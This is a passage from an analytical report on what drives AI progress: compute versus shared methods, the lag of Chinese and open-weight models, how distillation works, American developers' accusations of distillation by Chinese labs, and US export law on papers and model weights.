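
A rough check gives a similar answer. Training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress contributed a 7.5-fold gain. Because these gains multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms, which are 3.70 and 0.88. Compute therefore accounts for 3.70 of the total 4.58, or about four fifths of the combined gain.

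Methods mattered much more for reducing the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability. Among the major developers, the least compute any model needed to score 15% fell 50-fold. Shared progress and the developers' own advantages contributed about equally to that fall. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in score, and the model-specific remainder accounted for 47%.

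### What could change the result

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so the team relied on a third party's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations. That looks high, since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released several months later, is 5 × 10²⁶, though Epoch calls this figure speculative too. An estimate that was much too high would also explain the large negative remainder in the table, because the equation would then predict a better score than GPT-4.5 got. Other explanations are possible, including diminishing returns from very large training runs.

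The estimates also depend on which models are included. Mertens and colleagues reran the regression on the 61 models from major developers with the highest compute use. In this group, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.47 instead of 0.79, and shared progress added 0.80. By the usual conversion, shared progress is then equivalent to about a 51-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold increase.

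To avoid the uncertain estimates, the team also repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 became the top model, with a score of 73.2%, and the team again found that compute was the main cause of improvement. But the compute it lists for DeepSeek-V3, about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, is what the formula gives for all 671 billion weights instead of the 37 billion that the model uses for each token. Epoch AI's figure is 3.4 × 10²⁴, about 18 times lower and only about four times as much as Llama 2 70B needed. (The published breakdown for DeepSeek-V3 also has an arithmetical error, since its parts add up to 1.2 and the stated total is 2.5.)

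The next table repeats the rough check under each of these changes, again leaving out the developer's own advantage and the model-specific remainder.

| Assumption | Growth in compute | Shared progress | Compute's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's main figures | 5,000-fold | 7.5-fold | 81% |
| GPT-4.5's compute was a tenth of the estimate | 500-fold | 7.5-fold | 76% |
| Shared progress as measured in the 61 largest models | 5,000-fold | 51-fold | 68% |
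| DeepSeek-V3 as the end point, with Epoch AI's compute figure | 4-fold | 7.5-fold | 41% |

The last row is the least exact, because correcting the compute of every mixture-of-experts model would also change the fitted values. Still, it suggests that the study's main result describes how OpenAI took the lead much better than it describes how DeepSeek got close. DeepSeek used only a few times as much compute as Meta had in 2023 and made up most of the difference with better methods and data.

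"Secret sauce" is also a misleading name for the developer's own advantage, because the term covers anything a company consistently did better than others, secret or not. One example is Minitron 4B, the Nvidia model that reached 15% with so little compute. Its recorded compute would be enough to train four billion weights on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia had cut the model down from a larger one and then trained it to imitate the larger model, where most of the work had already been done. The equation counts the result partly as Nvidia's own advantage, even though Nvidia published the technique for other companies to read.

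The study has very little data on the companies whose secrets matter most. It estimates OpenAI's advantage at a factor of about ten, but the statistical error is so large that the true factor could plausibly be anything from a fifth to several hundred. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain.

The team also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because it had no data on the compute that such models use while answering. The main analysis therefore excludes o1's training method, one of the clearest cases of a valuable secret. When the team included the ten models, compute became less important at the frontier but was still the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, shortly after other laboratories had begun to release their own reasoning models.

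Relying on one test seems to have distorted the findings less. On a set of hard mathematics problems, compute's share at the frontier was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last, close to the MMLU-Pro result.

### How fast methods improve in a year

Researchers often express progress in methods as the factor by which the compute needed for the same result falls each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the requirement halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range of five to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors of 5.3 to 1.8. They based the estimate on how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted ordinary text.

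The MIT data alone can yield very different rates. The first four rows below use the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods. The last two rows use the study's full two and a half years, so they give minimum rates.

| What is compared | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| All models, MMLU-Pro | 7.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| All models, hard mathematics | 11-fold | 4.4-fold |
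| 122 models from major developers | 2.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| The 61 largest of those 122 | 51-fold | 11-fold |
| Least compute to score 15%, major developers | 50-fold | At least 4.8-fold |
| Least compute to score 15%, all developers | 8,000-fold | At least 36-fold |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the least compute anyone has needed to reach a given score with an average over hundreds of models. The minimum depends on a single model, which may have been derived from one that took much more compute to train, as Minitron was, or trained unusually heavily for the test. The average includes many models whose developers never tried to save compute.

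The rate of improvement also depends on the subject tested. Developers can write endless maths problems with answers that a program can check, so maths scores may improve faster than general knowledge. Some methods save a larger proportion of compute in large models than in small ones, so no single rate can describe both. The samples of major developers' models are also small, and chance could produce a gain as large as 2.2-fold.

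The 3.5-fold average isn't a steady rate. The MIT team found nearly all of the gain by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and none after it. Data from only the first two periods would have shown a gain of about tenfold a year, while data from only the last two would have shown no progress.

These rates don't measure how much progress came from publications, because "shared" progress also includes better training data, tricks that several companies found independently, and methods that spread when people changed jobs.

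### Why copying cannot close a tenfold gap

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead at the frontier without better access to compute. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion in an April 2026 essay comparing the options open to companies with few chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers whether a company outspent by that much could catch up by copying the leaders' methods.

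Suppose a leader has ten units of compute and a follower has one. If the leader invents a method that triples what each unit can do, it has 30 units of effective compute, and its advantage grows from tenfold to thirtyfold. If the follower then copies the method, it has three effective units, and the advantage falls back to tenfold. Copying can cancel the leader's advantage in methods but not its advantage in compute. To narrow the gap further without more compute, the follower would need methods that the leader doesn't have.

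It is hard for a laboratory to keep making up for less computing power with better methods, because the leader can copy those methods too. Large laboratories read the research literature, and published methods are easy to copy. Meta could study MiniMax's CISPO and recommend it within a few months, while MiniMax had no comparable description of how OpenAI trains its models. People also move in both directions. Epoch AI mentions researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral, and the many who leave universities for companies with more chips.

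Copying a method also takes compute, first for experiments to find workable settings and then for a full training run. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They could have skipped most of those experiments if published or leaked methods had contained everything they needed to know.

Epoch AI doubts that companies with few chips will invent better methods faster than their rivals. Scarcity does encourage bold attempts to save compute, and Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with MLA and GRPO. But a company with more chips can test more ideas, and it can pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save more compute as training runs grow, which favours companies that can afford the largest runs.

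The leading laboratories also use most of their compute for experiments, so the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai don't show how many more experiments those companies would have needed without other people's papers. Much of a leader's money goes on exploration that a follower doesn't have to repeat, including ideas that the leader has shown don't work, so a tenfold gap in total spending may overstate the follower's disadvantage. Epoch AI presents its conclusion as a judgement from limited evidence and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that would overturn it.

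### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the remaining gap by how long ago the leaders had models as good as the follower's current best. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Open-weight models from all countries have recently been closer to the best closed models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the same index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis. The four-month and seven-month averages cover different periods, so the difference between them is weak evidence of how Chinese models compare with other open-weight models.

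The index is also imprecise for any single model. Epoch AI gives the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. For most of 2025, the institute had put the lag at six to ten months. Its estimate concerns cyber tasks, so it could differ from Epoch AI's without either being wrong. In CAISI's broader tests, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as an American model released six months earlier, which is also within the four-to-seven-month range.

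The lag depends heavily on whether developers can see the test questions. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models to be four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This pattern can arise without cheating. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many laboratories, in China and elsewhere, routinely buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind.

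Developers can also be ahead on some tests and behind on others, and a lead given as a single number of months averages over these differences. According to the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

Some widely quoted comparisons measure a gap in scores rather than a lag in time. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a Stanford figure that the best Chinese model trails the best American one by 2.7% on Arena, down from 17% in 2023. Arena scores come from people choosing between two models' answers. People may barely notice a difference on everyday requests even if one model is far better at difficult work, so a 2.7% gap could still mean a lag of many months.

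Reports from November 2026 suggest that the Chinese lag had stopped shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. A recent change in the index's method had lowered the Chinese scores slightly. The headline figure of "up to nine months" is a forecast of how long the lag could become if American companies succeed in preventing distillation.

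All these estimates count from a model's release date. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Chinese laboratories tend to release their best models sooner after finishing them than Anthropic and OpenAI do. The two-month figure is the article's own guess.

### Why a lag doesn't show how much came from papers

Many things help or hinder a follower, so the same lag can have very different causes. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed a fairly constant distance behind because the compute gap hasn't changed much. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats the steady lag as a sign that Chinese companies train each new generation of models on the outputs of American ones. The institute is an advocacy group, but even a neutral reader couldn't settle the question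 from the lag alone, because both explanations fit a lag of about seven months.

The Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, has tried to break down the lag by cause. According to ChinaTalk's account, it estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It credits distillation with helping the Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months, leaving a lag close to the one Epoch AI measures.

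The 13 months are sensitive to the yearly rates discussed above. To convert a compute ratio into time, an analyst has to assume how fast effective compute grows at the frontier:

lead in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

A 16-fold ratio implies a lead of 13 months if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. The lead would be 19 months with sixfold growth and ten months with 30-fold growth. Estimates of progress in methods vary so widely that none of these rates is absurd. The amount left for distillation to explain would range from about three months to 12.

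Published methods can be very important without changing the lag at all, even though the institute's division seems to leave nothing for them. Suppose American laboratories have 16 units of compute and Chinese ones have one, and a published method doubles what both can do. The ratio is still 16 and the lead 13 months. If the Americans had kept the method secret and nobody in China had discovered it, the ratio would be 32 and the lead about 16 months. Publication would have saved the Chinese laboratories three months, but comparing the two countries' models would not reveal this. A long series of such methods could save them years.

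The lag also depends on things other than published research. Chinese companies have rented American chips in other Asian countries, and Reuters has reported that Z.ai delayed releases after such chips became harder to access, according to Tom's Hardware. If the lag grows as a result, that won't mean Chinese researchers have learned less from publications. Companies can also save money by waiting, according to ChinaTalk, because specialist data sets and practice environments for reinforcement learning often cost much less a few months after the leading laboratories have bought them.

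To measure how much papers contribute, researchers would have to compare teams that had similar chips, data and starting models, where only some of the teams knew the published method. DAPO came fairly close to this for one method, because its team started from the same public model as DeepSeek and used no answers from R1. No one has done anything similar for a whole frontier model, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will.

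## What access to a closed model gives that papers do not

The DAPO team had a published method and a public base model, but no answers from R1. A laboratory that can also use a closed model learns what is possible, gets help with its own research and programming, and collects answers on which to train another model. A paper can show what is possible fairly well, but it can't provide the help, and it provides answers only if its authors publish them as data.

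### Knowing what is possible

Competitors could learn from OpenAI's o1 announcement alone that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning. A customer can learn more by giving the model new problems, seeing where it fails, and noting how long it takes and what it costs. This helps a laboratory decide what to work on. A team whose own model stops halfway through long programming jobs has more reason to keep trying to fix this once it has seen a rival's model finish them.

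Much of what access to a closed model reveals soon appears in print anyway. DeepSeek's September report, for example, lists scores for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol next to those of its own model. To hide a model's abilities from readers in one country, a company more or less has to hide them from everyone by not releasing or announcing the model.

### Help with research and programming

Access to a closed model can also make published papers more useful. A reader of a paper on reinforcement learning still has to write the program, debug it and run the experiments, and a closed model can do part of this work. Inherent's agent Faraday, which recreates figures from papers, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to write the code.

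In its September report on misuse, Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using Claude to develop its internal training software and to research architectures and reinforcement-learning environments, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Closed developers publish almost nothing about their training software and practice tasks, so a capable assistant for that work is valuable. But customers get general programming skill from Claude, not Anthropic's training code.

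A laboratory without access to a closed model could use an open-weight model for the same jobs. Its only disadvantage would be the gap between that model and the best closed one, which recent estimates put at a few months. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that frontier companies' use of their own models to speed up research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years. If it does, the same gap will be a bigger disadvantage.

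### How distillation works

Answers are the gain that governments and companies argue about most. To distil one model into another, a developer goes through these steps:

1. It collects questions or tasks, such as mathematics problems.
2. A strong model, the teacher, answers them.
3. The developer discards bad answers, for instance by checking results against known solutions.
4. A training program takes a second model, the student, through each remaining answer token by token. At each position it adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next token more probable.

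The last step differs from pretraining only in the source of the text. Both minimize −log s, where s is the student's probability for the next token.

The text leaves out most of what the teacher computed. Before choosing a token, the teacher gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it has to continue "The largest city in Australia is" and gives Sydney 90%, Melbourne 9%, and everything else 1% between them. A student that trains on the text sees "Sydney". It doesn't see that Melbourne was a reasonable second choice and "Paris" was not. With the full probabilities, the program can lower this quantity instead, where t(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and s(x) the student's:

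−Σₓ t(x) log s(x)

The student then learns about Sydney, Melbourne and Paris from a single example. Training on the text would have the same effect on average if the teacher continued the same sentence many times, but it would be slow. In 100 continuations, Melbourne would come up about nine times, and chance could easily make it six or twelve. In a long answer, the same opening hardly ever recurs, so the student gets one sample at each position.

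Anyone with a model's weights can compute the probability it assigns to every possible next token, but a closed service returns only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on a model's text alone, but the word is now usually used that way, and this is the practice the American companies are complaining about.

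Many closed models also withhold their full reasoning and show only an answer or a summary, while R1 writes its reasoning out in full. A worked solution of 5,000 tokens gives a student model 5,000 predictions to practise, while the answer alone may give it three. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the withheld text "protected reasoning" and warns that it can help others reproduce a model's abilities.

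### What fades as the student gets smaller

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models of four sizes, using the 800,000 examples it did not publish. Epoch AI compares the results on the AIME contest, the easier MATH problems and the GPQA science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
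| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scores about nine tenths as high as R1 on AIME, with 32 billion total weights to R1's 671 billion. The smallest scores little more than a third as high as R1, yet it still solves 84% of the MATH problems. One likely reason is that harder problems take more steps, so a small loss of reliability at each step lowers the success rate much more on them than on easy problems. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes 20 steps without an error in 90% of attempts and 100 steps in 61%. At 98.5%, those rates fall to 74% and 22%.

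Scientific knowledge also declines in the smaller students. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%. R1 scores 46.5 points above that level, and the smallest student only 8.8. The students differ in more than size, however. DeepSeek started the two smallest from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, which probably raises their MATH scores.

Epoch AI also tried to estimate how much pretraining compute distillation saves. On MATH, the distilled Qwen models did as well as ordinary models that would need "multiple orders of magnitude" more compute. On GPQA, the saving was only several-fold. Olmo 3, whose recipe included distillation, beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its other improvements also contributed, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit. Its overall guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation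 cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities.

Distillation would still matter to a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power. Unlike copying a published method, it can narrow the gap between them, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI doubts that distillation closes the gap completely, and points out that the leaders could keep their best models private or offer them only to chosen customers.

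### Why a developer still needs reinforcement learning

For a small model with a good teacher, distillation can work better than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried both on Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 47% on the AIME after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% after training on R1's answers. But distillation needs a teacher like R1, which DeepSeek trained mostly with reinforcement learning.

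A student that only reads good solutions also gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Once it makes an error the teacher would not have made, it faces a situation its examples don't cover. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, including the failed ones. It can also reward a solution that is better than the teacher's, whereas distillation only rewards resemblance to the teacher. Epoch AI cites Nathan Lambert, the first author of *Tülu 3*, for the view that good reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, along with the practice environments and software to run it. Ai2, for example, trained Olmo 3 on worked examples, then improved it further with reinforcement learning.

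A closed model can also help with reinforcement learning, by writing practice tasks or grading attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, using it as a reward model. This would help most with everyday requests, which no program can grade. DeepSeek had already had trouble with its own learned graders for these requests when it trained R1. A paper can describe the criteria, but the reader still needs a grader that can apply them.

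### Who may use the closed models

American developers limit access by place and by purpose. OpenAI does not offer its service in mainland China, and in June 2024 it told developers there that it would start blocking their traffic on 9 July. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China. Anthropic gave its reason as "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). In February 2026 it confirmed that it offered no commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

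The limits on how customers may use a closed model apply in every country. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training a competing system without permission. A start-up in Paris that pays for Claude can still break its contract by distilling it, which means training another model on its answers. These restrictions are contractual, and distillation itself is not illegal.

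### What the American companies allege

Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024, before the dispute became public. After R1 came out in January 2025, the press reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained it on answers from OpenAI's models.

According to Scientific American, DeepSeek replied to Nature's peer reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, including any AI-written text already there. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called this as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' reproductions had shown that DeepSeek's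 recipe was good enough without OpenAI's answers. DAPO supports him by showing that DeepSeek could have trained R1 without those answers, but it does not prove that DeepSeek did so.

OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to American lawmakers. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. DeepSeek did not immediately respond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Anthropic published its first figures later that month and much larger ones in September. The figures count exchanges, each consisting of one request and the model's reply.

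| Accuser and date | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July |
| | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
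| | Z.ai | Over 3.4 million exchanges, June and July |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People associated with Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 requests, around 24 and 25 July |

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about four billion tokens and that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Lambert thought that much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how many answers a company trained on or how much its model improved.

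The counts also depend on what Anthropic includes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* describes an earlier letter to two senators, which gave 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba from April to June. The September figure for May to July, 151 million, is more than five times as high. Infobae gives a peak of almost three million exchanges a day, so July can account for at most 93 million. That leaves at least 58 million for May and June, more than the letter's total for April to June, so the letter must have covered only part of the activity.

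OpenAI's claim is more limited. The company described attempts to extract protected reasoning but gave no success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. It also offered no hard evidence of the link to Moonshot, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Anthropic said more about its evidence in February, when it claimed to have traced requests to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this because only Anthropic has the records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*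 (2026).

Few of the accused companies have answered in detail. The three that Anthropic named in February had said nothing publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot responded in July, after a White House adviser accused it of copying Anthropic's Fable model. It denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Both sides could be partly right. K3's new architecture is public and outsiders have studied it, but Moonshot could still have used Claude's answers in post-training.

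### What Chinese documents show

Some Chinese researchers have openly described training on American models' answers. In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which ran as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. These examples come from the papers:

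- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used GPT-4o mini to translate them. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.
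- In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents, then trained a smaller model to make such plans.

This is better evidence than an accusation because the researchers named the teacher themselves, but in these examples the students learned only particular skills, not everything the teacher could do. Reuters did not take a random sample, so its review can't show what share of Chinese developers work this way. According to the review, the practice had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to get cheap models into factories, but does not tell companies to use American teachers.

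A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays once for the answer to a hard question and can reuse it indefinitely. The Shanghai researchers who used o1 warned, however, that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation explains why Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, takes the second view, and expects that preventing the extraction of American models' answers would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. The published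 research on GRPO, latent attention and Kimi K2 supports him, at least in showing that Chinese laboratories do serious research of their own. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete.

### Whether safeguards delayed GLM-5.5

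If distillation matters as much as Washington believes, better protection of American models should slow Chinese releases. Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that this had begun to happen (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion weights, that month, but two unnamed people said it was behind schedule. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible.

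The claim that the safeguards caused the delay depends on one anonymous person, who said they were "partly" responsible. Z.ai did not immediately respond. Large training runs also fall behind for ordinary technical reasons, and someone close to the company might prefer to blame American measures rather than its own engineers.

A chip shortage could instead explain the delay. The same person said that new American limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Those limits took effect only on 19 November, a week before Reuters reported the delay, so they can't explain much of it. But Reuters had linked earlier delays at Z.ai to trouble renting chips elsewhere in Asia.

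Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects safeguards against distillation to affect post-training first, and so the smaller updates between major releases, while limits on computing power affect the long pretraining runs behind new flagships. If he is right, the safeguards should have held back GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai released it on 23 November, three days before the Reuters story, and claimed that it matched models three or four times its size. GLM-5.5, the delayed model, needs a large new training run. This suggests that limited access to chips caused the delay, although nobody outside Z.ai knows how good GLM-5.4 would have been with more of Claude's answers, or how far GLM-5.5 had got in its training.

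The report's forecast for Moonshot is only about chips. The company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.ai's next few releases should provide more evidence about distillation. If GLM-5.5 comes out soon after Z.ai finds enough chips, while the American safeguards against distillation are still in place, it will be hard to argue that a lack of answers from American models delayed it.

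## Whether restricting access to closed models cuts off only part of the flow

A Z.ai engineer who loses access to Claude can still read Ai2's papers, download Nvidia's weights and test a model on American benchmarks. In May 2024, when the US Commerce Department was considering export controls on closed models, Josep Bori of the research company GlobalData told Verdict that the industry seemed to be shifting towards open models. He questioned how much controls on closed models alone could achieve.

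His doubt can be spelled out as an argument with four premises:

1. Useful knowledge about AI moves between countries through several channels.
2. Restricting access to closed models closes only one of them.
3. The other channels carry enough to matter.
4. The restricted country has the people and computers to use what it receives.

The first two premises are enough to show that a restriction cuts off only part of the flow, but the part that remains could be tiny. A government that wants to know whether the other country could still build strong models also needs to know whether the last two premises are true.

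### Whether the channels depend on each other

Knowledge moves through several channels. GRPO reached Mistral through papers, Muon reached Moonshot through a blog post and code, and Llama reached China as a file. But some of these channels may depend on access to closed models. Buck Shlegeris suspects that developers trained open-weight models partly on the outputs of other models. If he is right, a ban that kept Chinese laboratories away from Claude would also make their next open-weight models worse, and everyone who downloads those models would get less from them.

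Restricting access to closed models affects weights and training data much more than methods. The DAPO team matched DeepSeek's score without using any answers from R1, and Jianlin Su published rotary encoding before ChatGPT existed. A ban on one country also leaves developers elsewhere free to use closed models. If a French company uses Claude to improve its model, within Anthropic's terms, and publishes the weights, a laboratory in Hangzhou can download them.

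### What American export law leaves open

The US Export Administration Regulations, enforced by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover software and technical information as well as goods, so emailing a file abroad can count as an export. Published material is outside these rules. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, information counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website. Authors may also send an unpublished manuscript, data set or algorithm to a foreign co-author or journal reviewer if they intend to make it public on acceptance. This exclusion has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use to make guns, but none for AI.

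A preprint on a new training method is therefore outside the rules, as are the data, code and weights of Olmo 3. The exclusion doesn't cover a private message explaining an unpublished training trick to an engineer in Hangzhou. An open-weight model is a harder case if its licence forbids users to redistribute it, because the exclusion applies only when there is no such restriction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* contains another exclusion, which protects work that scientists intend to publish but haven't yet. It applies to research whose results people in the field ordinarily share, as long as the researchers have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national-security reasons. The Bureau applies it even to joint work with organisations on the Entity List, its list of foreign bodies that need special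 permission to receive American technology, provided the work stays within fundamental research.

A laboratory that keeps its results secret loses this exclusion. If an American company held back a paper for six months to stay ahead of its rivals, as Google DeepMind reportedly does, the exclusion probably wouldn't cover the method during those months, but it would once the paper was public. Even a method that falls under the rules doesn't always need a licence, because the requirement depends on what the method is and who receives it.

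### Whether the government could stop publication

A government could try to remove these exclusions. The best-known test of that power concerns encryption, which the United States once regulated as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He had described it in both an English-language paper and source code, according to the 1996 court decision, which the digital-rights group EFF has put online. In 1995 he sued for the right to publish both without a licence.

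The trial judge held that source code was speech under the First Amendment and later found the export rules unconstitutional. In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld her ruling two to one and called the rules "a prepublication licensing scheme". The majority also stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999).

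The case doesn't prove that the government can't control the publication of code, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* explains that the appeals court withdrew the 1999 opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the court sent the case back without deciding it. Bernstein lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing, meaning he couldn't show enough harm from the new rules to sue over them.

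The case still suggests how courts would treat a ban on AI papers. A paper on reinforcement learning and its code closely resemble Snuffle's paper and source code. Weights are less like speech, since nobody can follow an argument by reading 671 billion numbers. A court could protect the publication of papers and code while allowing the government to restrict weights.

Publication is also hard to restrict in practice. Anthropic can refuse customers in China and still serve those in the United States, but a public website can't reliably hide a paper from Chinese readers while showing it to American ones. To keep a method from China, the U.S. government would have to keep it from most American researchers too.

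### The short life of the control on weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration created the first American export control on AI model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. It also covered the weights of closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could receive such weights without a licence if they met security conditions.

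The rule exempted all published weights. Users could also train a published model further with up to 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and sometimes more, without needing a licence for the resulting model. That number is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for all of DeepSeek R1's training.

A further exemption applied to closed models no better than the best open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a stronger one was free to download. The training-computation threshold for the control would therefore have risen each time a better open-weight model was released. If a Chinese laboratory had published a model as good as closed models trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, the control would no longer have applied to American models trained with fewer.

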